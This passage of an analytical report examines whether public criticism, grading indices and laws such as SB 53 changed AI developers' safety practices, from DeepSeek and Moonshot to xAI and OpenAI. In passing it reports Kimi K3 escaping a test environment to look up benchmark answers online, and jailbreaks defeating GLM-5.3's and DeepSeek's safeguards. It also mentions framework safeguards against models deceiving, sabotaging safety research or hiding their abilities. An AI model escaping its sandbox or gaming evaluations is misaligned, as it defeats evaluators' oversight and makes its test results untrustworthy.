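DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, for outside testing. According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026), Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The two agreed on the fee in advance so that it did not depend on the results. DeepSeek would have had little reason to accept these terms if it only wanted a flattering report.

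In December DeepSeek published a safety framework. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

| How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
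| Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Nothing further |
| Equal to that model or above it | More analysis, mitigation and approval |
| At the global frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

DeepSeek must also test these models without the filters on its own service, since people who download the weights will run them that way.

The lower tiers have their own weakness, because they depend on what other companies have released. Whenever a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can do the same without further checks. If several developers adopt this rule, each can cite the others' releases to justify its own while all their models become more dangerous. Only the top tier refers to a limit that DeepSeek sets for itself.

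Little evidence connects DeepSeek's framework to the American criticism. TechNode reports no such link, and the framework's contents suggest other influences. Its four risk areas closely match the four in the EU Code of Practice. "Red lines" are central both to it and to a model framework that Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote for Chinese developers in July 2025. Chinese officials had also moved in this direction with updated guidance in September 2025, which covered weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and misuse of open-source models. The guidance was not binding, and China's mandatory checks before release deal mostly with political content and ordinary security. American criticism may have made the subject harder for DeepSeek to ignore, but the framework came 22 months after Amodei's interview, and by then the company had several other reasons to write one.

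### The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it had not promised anyone outside China a safety framework. Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.ai had made that promise, but none of the three had published a framework by November 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* repeated the finding in its June 2026 version. It is unclear whether any has done so since. Several Western signatories had also failed to publish one, but the same paper cites a Concordia survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

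In August 2026 Zhipu took a more visible step than publishing a framework when it held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A governance researcher at Concordia, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Zhipu also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

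Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Unlike Amodei's criticism the year before, the paper named the model and published figures. It also acknowledged that defenders could use GLM-5.3 to secure their own systems.

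### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, went further than delaying a release. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, it said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking before releasing it openly. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Moonshot tried to limit its model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Moonshot had noticed that this ability improved as the model's later training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and receives rewards for success. It removed both but kept the general coding work. It then compared this model with a version trained without the cuts, using an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as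 the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must get the program to run code of the attacker's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, which had the cuts, solved 81%.

The cut lowered the share of tasks the model solved from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failures but left it a very capable hacking tool. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. By Moonshot's own figures, the model would have set a new high among these open models without the cut, but instead it scored just below DeepSeek's. Outsiders can test the released model, but only Moonshot has the uncut version, so nobody else can confirm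 how much difference the cut made.

Leaving material out of training has an advantage over a filter because users have nothing to switch off. But the omission is not permanent, since someone with the weights, enough computing power and a collection of security data could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out.

Moonshot's stated reason was that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company added that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Like DeepSeek's lower tiers, this principle would let Moonshot publish a more dangerous model each time the frontier advanced.

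Named criticism did come first. In July, a few days before Kimi K3's weights were due, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits. In August, K3 drew more scrutiny when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

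Chinese rules are a weaker explanation. About a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. The proposal was only a draft, and a week is too short to retrain a model of this size, although Moonshot may have known of the government's plans earlier. The July assessment left three months for retraining, which is more plausible. Neither AsiaOne nor Maier reports that Moonshot credited any critic, and the company may have been alarmed by its own results, since the uncut version solved nearly three times as many tasks as K3.

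### Whose interests the criticism served

Many people in China saw Amodei's statement as an attack on a competitor. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translates several reactions from WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. One writer agreed that safety was important but warned against people who use it as a shield for "technological hegemony", and another complained of double standards.

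The American critics did have interests at stake. In the interview where he criticised DeepSeek's safeguards, Anthropic's chief, Amodei, also described the company as a new competitor and argued for banning sales of another Nvidia chip to China. American companies that charge for access lose business when a free model is nearly as good. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, argued in 2026 that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* objected that a few leading laboratories were promoting the story that open models are dangerous and their own closed models protect the public. The US government's motives were more openly geopolitical. President Trump's AI plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models in particular, and the White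 House accused Moonshot of using banned chips in the same month as the K3 assessment.

But Chinese testers, who had no obvious reason to help Anthropic or the White House, found problems too. They include the group that reported gaps in DeepSeek's controls in October 2026. In November 2025 a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government tested 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. It worried partly about how often people without expertise could get complete attack code.

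The critics' motives did more to weaken the pressure on DeepSeek. A company has a reason to meet its critics' demands if doing so will end the criticism. Even if DeepSeek had added every safeguard Amodei wanted, he would still have argued for cutting off its access to chips, and the House committee would still have objected to where it stored its data.

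## Measured effects of naming and grading companies

Google, xAI and DeepSeek all made changes after critics named them, but other pressures could explain each change. To isolate the effect of publicity, researchers have to measure the same conduct before and after it, ideally also at companies that nobody named. Few have done this, and the best evidence comes from outside AI safety.

### The Gender Shades audit

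In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that classify people in photographs as male or female. Existing sets of test photographs included few people with dark skin, only 5.4% in one case, so a program could fail on them and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of members of parliament, 46.4% of whom had darker skin, and calculated a separate error rate for each combination of skin type and sex. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women.

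The two researchers told the companies about these results privately before telling the public, much as computer security researchers do when they find a flaw. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies a copy of the paper that left out the companies' names. The New York Times named the companies on 9 February 2018.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after the private notice and the others after about six months. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points (the paper prints these differences with a percent sign). IBM's rate fell least, from roughly 35% to 17%.

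The retest added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
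| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37% and Kairos's was 22.50%. Neither program made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

The last column doesn't prove that naming works, because the comparison can't fully separate the effect of naming from general progress in the technology. The cells for Amazon and Kairos are empty because nobody had tested them in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose these two at random from the companies that hadn't been named. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

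The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, whereas Google has never credited the parliamentarians' letter with any effect. IBM's timing also suggests that publicity was not the only cause. Its new version came out two weeks after the *Times* article, so the company had probably started work on it before being publicly named. A private warning from researchers who clearly planned to publish may have been enough to prompt that work.

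### Why the companies could fix the fault quickly

The fault that Gender Shades identified was unusually easy to correct. IBM and Microsoft both blamed unrepresentative training data, which a company can fix by collecting more photographs. The fix did not reduce overall performance, since overall error rates at the named companies fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Tightening a weapons filter, by contrast, usually does reduce performance.

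The fault was also easy to recheck, because anyone with ordinary paid access to the programs could run the photographs through them again and compare two numbers. The researchers had withheld the photographs from the companies, which made it harder to train a program to pass that one test, but their paper described them well enough for someone to build a similar set.

Outside retesting was necessary. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the audit, compared with 16.97% in the retest. IBM counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer. Both figures may be accurate, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

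The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. On that task, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. To collect more varied faces, IBM also built a dataset from Flickr photographs whose owners had not agreed to their use in face recognition.

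In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police from using its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. These decisions went far beyond the audit's recommendations. They came two years later, after campaigners, senators and several cities had taken up the issue, and Amazon had not been in the original audit. Gender Shades supplied some of the evidence for that campaign, but nobody can say how much of the outcome it caused.

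### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

A study of American workplaces comes much closer to isolating the effect of publicity. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. In May 2009, it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. It did not announce this rule publicly.

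Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Employers did not know about the cutoff, so they had no reason to negotiate their penalties below it. Johnson then examined inspectors' findings over the next three years at *other* nearby workplaces in the same sector, whose managers had probably seen the coverage.

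OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly. Johnson's *Online Appendix* shows that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by about 24 percentage points, so Johnson scaled up the results to estimate the effect of an actual release. Inspectors normally found about 2.3 violations per visit at workplaces within five kilometres, and a press release lowered that by about 1.7. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports this as a 73% fall. The effect weakened with distance, to about 0.7 fewer violations across a 50-kilometre radius, and did not clearly fade over the three years.

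Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The figure depends on the method, and an earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), put it at 40 or more by counting only inspected workplaces within five kilometres. Even the lower figure is large, given that a press release takes a press officer a few hours.

The draft also compared OSHA regions with and without the $40,000 cutoff before 2009. In the two regions that had used it for years, neighbouring workplaces had improved when an employer's penalty crossed it. In the other regions, a penalty just above $40,000 had made no difference to the neighbours, so it is unlikely that the size of the fine explains the improvement.

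Most critics of AI companies, however, want to change the company they name, and the study's evidence for that effect is much weaker. Employers that crossed the cutoff had fewer violations at later inspections, but Johnson had only 468 of these inspections to study. After excluding inspections that followed an accident, a complaint or a referral, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The study's strong result is about employers that were not themselves named. If it carried over to AI, criticism of xAI might do more to keep other developers publishing model cards than to change xAI.

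### Why a rival's post is different

OSHA's press releases had advantages over a researcher's post on X, because an inspector had been inside the workplace, compared it with a legal standard and imposed a fine. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who criticised xAI over Grok 4, had no such access and worked for a competitor.

Johnson doubts that managers who read an OSHA press release improved mainly because the agency could inspect them next. If they had been preparing for an inspection, they should have concentrated on the violations described in the press release, but they reduced other violations by just as much. Also, within ten kilometres, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations in areas with relatively high union membership and no change in other areas. Johnson concludes that managers feared what workers would do with the information.

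Customers can also put pressure on a company that has been publicly named. For example, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. A former head of OSHA also told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients worried more about press releases than about fines. The remark is third-hand, but it is plausible because OSHA's fines were low.

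So publicity worked best when it reached people who could penalize the company for its conduct. In AI, these might be business customers or researchers whom every developer wants to hire. Ordinary users have less reason to act, because a missing report on biological weapons doesn't affect how well a chatbot works for them. The officials who pursued X over Grok's images were the AI critics most like OSHA, since they could enforce a law and impose large fines.

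Johnson's study would be very hard to repeat for AI companies. There are only a dozen or so leading developers, and critics do not choose their targets by a hidden cutoff. Everyone in the industry also reads the same posts, so there is no group of companies unaware of the criticism to use as a comparison.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers have graded AI developers repeatedly and looked at how the grades change. The longest-running of these projects is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information the company discloses about its main model, from the source of its training data to the results of its safety tests. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that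 he hoped comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve.

Developers' transparency scores rose at first after they were publicly graded. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that ten developers averaged 37 points in 2023 and that 14 developers, scored on the same indicators six months later, averaged 58. All eight companies in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one.

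Part of this rise came from a change of method. The team searched public documents for answers in 2023, but asked companies to submit reports in 2024. The companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, though some of it only clarified their practices, such as statements that a company used no human labour to create training data.

The 2025 average was 40.69, close to where it had started. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes this as a reversal of the earlier progress, but the comparison is rough because the researchers had made the test harder and kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same. A company could have published the same information as the year before and still lost points.

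Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its next one. Companies also lost interest in taking part. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 that the team contacted did in 2025. One that declined said its staff were too busy. The team compiled reports for six others itself, including xAI, which scored 14 for Grok 3 and tied for last place with the image company Midjourney.

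Two low-scoring developers improved while two early leaders fell behind, a difference the average does not show. Amazon scored 12 in 2023, the lowest score in the index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 25. By 2025 they had reached 39 and 66, so both kept most of their gains even on the harder test. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-last in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in the final year alone, according to Stanford HAI.

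Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little reward for a high one. That explanation fits the 2025 index, in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. If it is right, grading can lead the worst performers to improve without giving the others a reason to stay ahead. However, with so few companies and no ungraded group for comparison, some of the movement could be ordinary fluctuation.

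The index also measures disclosure, much of it unrelated to safety. A company could earn points for publishing its water use or organisational chart even if its model would help anyone make a nerve agent. Companies scored poorly on the indicators closest to safeguards. Only four of the 13, not including Google, had tested their model's risks before release and published the results with it. Three published evidence of how well their protections worked.

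One fairly clear gain is in disclosure about security. Most signatories of the White House commitments had scored zero for protecting model weights, but in 2025 eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed their measures against theft. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to disclosures that companies made for the index. The two groups of companies are not the same, but researchers did ask a specific question and get answers. It is unclear whether any company improved its security or only described what it already had.

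### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is more relevant to the disputes over Google and xAI because it grades how companies test for danger and control it. An outside panel reviews the evidence in six categories and gives grades from A+ to F. The table shows six companies' overall grades, and their ranks where these are clear.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
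|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (1st) | C+ (1st) | C+ (1st) |
| OpenAI | C (2nd) | C+ (2nd) | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− (3rd) | C (3rd) | C |
| xAI | D (4th) | D (4th) | F (7th) |
| Meta | D (5th) | D (6th) | Above F (4th) |
| DeepSeek | F (7th) | D (7th) | F |

The first two columns come from the Future of Life Institute and the third from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

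The July 2025 grades do not reflect Grok 4, so comparing them with December's gives some idea of what that summer's criticism achieved. xAI's grade for risk assessment rose from F to D, probably because it had published a model card. Its grade for its safety framework stayed at D+, even though a final version had replaced the draft. Its grades for current harms, governance and information sharing all fell, and its overall score dropped slightly, from 1.23 to 1.17 on a scale where an A is worth 4.

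The changes in rank by July 2026 may have been smaller than they sound. In December, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba in eighth. Meta was 0.07 points behind xAI, so a small change in score could have moved it from sixth to fourth. xAI's fall to seventh is more significant because its grade also dropped from D to F. But xAI answered the institute's survey in December and not the next one, so the panel had less information about it. Meta skipped the December survey but answered the 2026 one, which may explain part of its rise.

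In July 2026, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all near the top of the ranking, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. They called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still got a C+, the same grade as in the two earlier editions. A stable grade can therefore hide the loss of an important promise, and the ranking puts little pressure on the leading company if its competitors weaken their promises too.

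### Objections to the panel and the method

The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, share its concerns. Reviewers who thought such risks unlikely would probably have given higher marks for existential safety, where no company got above a D in either 2025 edition. The grades could still be right, but they are expert opinions and depend on which experts the institute chooses.

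The method makes those opinions hard to check. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average of their grades. An outsider can read the evidence but can't tell which part of it lowered a company's grade. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, so a company can raise its grade directly by cooperating with the graders.

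Mistral, which got an F in July 2026, told Axios that the index penalises companies for releasing open models. It argued that customers who run such models can add the controls they need, and that outsiders can inspect them. A bank or a hospital can add those controls, but an attacker who downloads the same model will not. The Future of Life Institute itself acknowledged another bias in July 2025, when it gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades. It wrote that self-governance and public disclosure are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies already faced regulation that American ones did not.

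### Whether companies act on their grades

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios in July 2026 that its work was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, while almost none had been interested at first. But participation had stopped growing, since five of eight companies answered in December 2025 and five of nine in 2026. A response also shows only that somebody at the company thought the survey was worth answering. Tegmark may well be right, since employees do read these rankings, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

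The institute's advice to each company is a better test because it is specific enough to check. In July 2025 it told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to publish their full whistleblowing policies. By December both had shared details with the institute, and Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon. The institute also told Zhipu to publish its promised safety framework, but Zhipu still had none in November 2025. It told DeepSeek to fix its extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks before its next release, but DeepSeek's V4 Pro was still easy to jailbreak in May 2026.

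## Which cases led to changed conduct, and what else could explain it

Nobody has measured how criticism affects AI safeguards as carefully as Johnson measured how press releases affect workplaces. The next best method is to compare the four main cases and ask what other pressures each company was under.

| | Google | xAI's text models | Grok's images | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main critics | Journalists, PauseAI, British parliamentarians | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, watchdog groups | Ofcom, the European Commission, other governments | Anthropic's chief executive, a House committee, CAISI |
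| Demand | Safety reports by release day, and named testers with dates | No formal demand, though a model card with test results would have answered much of the criticism | Stop sexualising pictures of real people | Block help with weapons (other complaints concerned data, chips and censorship) |
| Critics' legal power | None | None | Large fines, and in Britain a possible court-ordered block | None over DeepSeek itself, though Washington controls chip exports |
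| First response | Promise of a report, 8 days after release | Changed prompts, 2 days after Marks's post | Image tool limited to subscribers, 3–4 days after Ofcom's contact | No direct reply known |
| Document | Cards 22 and 34 days after release, and faster reports for most later flagships | Model card 42 days after release | Not the issue | Safety details in September 2025, framework in December 2026 |
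| Safeguard | More protection against misuse, which Google attributes to its own tests | Weak keyword filters in July 2025 | Limits on Grok's public account | Still easy to jailbreak in May 2026, with some progress by October |
| Did it last? | Mostly, but with a thinner report for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Partly: xAI still publishes cards, sometimes late | Partly: the public flood stopped, but private requests still worked in early 2026 | Too early to tell |

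The companies seem to have moved fastest when critics could fine them, but xAI's record complicates this. In July 2025 xAI took four days to stop Grok 4 from searching for Musk's opinions after Willison, who had no power over the company, demonstrated the behaviour. That was about as fast as its first restriction on images. Both faults were embarrassing and anyone could see them. The missing model card was much less visible, and xAI took six weeks to publish it. Visibility may therefore matter as much as legal power, but four cases are too few to separate their effects.

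### xAI's August documents and European law

xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, and so is its final Risk Management Framework, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). That was 38 days after Marks's post, which fits the theory that criticism worked. It was also 18 days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, so the company may simply have been preparing to comply with the law.

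xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported its decision on 31 July, two days before the duties began.

The code gave xAI a good reason to finish its framework. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to confirm a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If xAI notified the Commission in early August, its four weeks would have run out around the end of the month.

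xAI had missed its own May deadline for the framework and let another three months pass, despite The Midas Project's public complaint. A new legal timetable explains fairly well why the framework appeared in August and not in June.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI explain the Grok 4 model card much less well. xAI released Grok 4 before 2 August 2025, and the EU can't enforce the rules on such models until two years after that date, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The code also lets companies keep most of their reporting private, so xAI could have followed it that summer without publishing anything about Grok 4.

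The law may still have helped indirectly, because a company that has written up its tests for a regulator can publish them with little extra work. Customers such as Willison had also asked for a card. But criticism from customers and rivals explains the card better than the law does, though the law better explains the framework. xAI is not known to have given a reason for publishing either document.

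The Information reported that xAI violated the framework soon afterwards by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks companies' safety practices, had spotted the violation, and its founder, Zach Stein-Perlman, accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly". No authority could yet punish xAI for this because neither SB 53 nor the Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect.

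The law explains less of what Google did in 2025. Google published both cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro months before the EU's duties began, and the full results for Deep Think one day before they began. The code probably influenced Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, which used the code's vocabulary, but it did not clearly require Google to publish so much. By the time of Gemini 4, Google also had to comply with SB 53, so nobody can credit the parliamentarians' letter alone for that model's report.

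DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of signatories, and SB 53 is unlikely to have influenced it much. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, business groups that opposed the bill argued that limiting its main duties to companies with over $500 million in revenue would miss small developers of powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as their example.

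### Model cards under SB 53

In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI updated its safety framework and called it the "Frontier AI Framework" (xAI (2025)), the law's term for the document it requires. In the introduction, xAI also promises to handle "catastrophic risks", the law's central concept. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, assesses that model's dangerous capabilities under the new framework. Whatever prompted xAI's first model card, legal duty is the most likely reason it kept publishing them in 2026.

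Even with the law in force, xAI published a model card late. The company, which now trades as SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, but its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. This was a public release, open to developers and to all users of Cursor, a coding tool, so the six-day gap looks like a breach of SB 53. SpaceXAI may still have complied, because the law lets a company put the required information in a separate document, but no such document is known.

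Forkast, a technology news site, reported that SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 with "no safety benchmarks of any kind", and contrasted this with the detailed card that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6. The software developer Osmani praised Grok 4.5's engineering and hoped that SpaceXAI would publish its safeguards. Both gave users' need to trust the product as their reason. California's attorney general has taken no publicly known action over the delay.

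European officials were no more vocal about the training-data summary that SpaceXAI filed separately for the same model. Maynard, who compared several developers' filings, found no public reaction to it from the Commission or the AI Office.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that the bill's author agreed in July 2025 to sort violations by seriousness. The committee's example of the least serious kind was "late publication of a required report", which a company would have had 30 days after a warning to correct. Under that rule, SpaceXAI would have faced no penalty for a six-day delay.

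Lawmakers later dropped the grace period, although business groups had asked for at least 60 days and complained that a "paperwork error" could cost $1 million. The text of the law that passed is therefore stricter about late reports than the July version.

SpaceXAI published a model card sooner for its next model, Grok 4.6, which it released on 12 August. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) criticized the company for releasing a second model in a row without a card, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* was online by 13 August, so the delay was about a day at most. The complaints about Grok 4.5 may have shortened the delay, but so may the law or better planning inside the company. A card that is one day late is nearly as useful to users as one published on time, but its test results can influence the decision to release only if the company had them before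 the launch.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta is a useful comparison because its Llama 4 model card gave about as little detail as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Meta did not face a campaign like the parliamentarians' letter.

Meta updated its safety framework to version 1.1 on 14 July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, 19 days before duties under the EU AI Act began. Meta refused to sign the EU code but still had to comply with the Act, so the approaching deadline may have prompted the update. A routine revision is just as plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their frameworks that spring.

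Meta fell in the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025 but rose in the AI Safety Index by July 2026. Both movements are hard to interpret because the first index's method changed, as did Meta's participation in the second.

It is unclear how fully Meta reported on the dangerous capabilities of the models it released after Llama 4, so the comparison shows only that a company can revise its framework without a public campaign against it. If Meta's model cards stayed thin while Google's and xAI's improved, that would be decent evidence that named criticism had an effect. If Meta's improved at the same pace, SB 53 would look like the main cause.

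### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also meant that critics no longer had to argue that a company should publish a framework. They could instead accuse it of breaking the one it had. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of this in February 2026, within about a week of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

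The argument had three steps:

1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework.
2. For such a model, the framework requires special safeguards against the AI itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release, and SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow its own framework.

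OpenAI disputed the second step. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tested GPT-5.3-Codex for this ability, and its internal experts agreed that the model lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it released with the model.

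This reply has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI clarified its rule in the same document it used to show it had followed the rule. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the original wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

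Calvin and The Midas Project both had an interest in showing that SB 53 could be enforced. Calvin's organization, Encode, had sponsored the bill, and The Midas Project had registered its support for it. OpenAI had at least as strong an interest in avoiding a fine.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No ruling on what the framework means is publicly known. This seriously limits criticism that relies on SB 53, because the public cannot tell whether officials rejected a complaint, are still examining it or never opened it. By contrast, a British MP who asks a minister about Google gets an answer on the record, though it may be evasive.

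The case also helps separate criticism from legal duty. OpenAI published its report with the model, as the law requires, and critics used it to look for a breach. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Companies choose their own safety plans and may change them, but they must not break them or lie about them. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer plans.

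### Whether criticism helped to produce SB 53

Criticism that fails to change a company's conduct might still matter if it sustains a norm until legislators make it law. On this theory, each time critics complained about a missing model card, they reminded the industry that releases should come with one, and SB 53 then made the practice mandatory.

Anthropic's letter supporting the bill fits the theory. The company wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and that without the law, competition could lead them to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, also says that SB 53 turns voluntary commitments into law, and that California's disclosures, unlike the EU's, are public. By making disclosures public, California adopted what critics of Google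 and xAI had wanted.

But there is little sign that lawmakers were responding to Google's delay or xAI's missing card. At a September 2025 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener argued that large developers had "all made those commitments" and should be open about them. Wiener mentioned neither episode. Adam Billen of Encode cited a letter in which California's attorney general criticised "a large AI developer", without naming the company.

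Wiener also avoided accusing companies in a TechCrunch interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. He said the public should not trust the industry to regulate itself, and added that he was "not casting aspersions on anyone".

A July 2025 TechCrunch article, *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of companies becoming less consistent about safety reports. It said Google had waited "months" to publish the model's report, which was an exaggeration.

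On 8 July 2025, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, the bill already required large developers to publish a report before or with each new model, so criticism of Grok 4 cannot have inspired that requirement.

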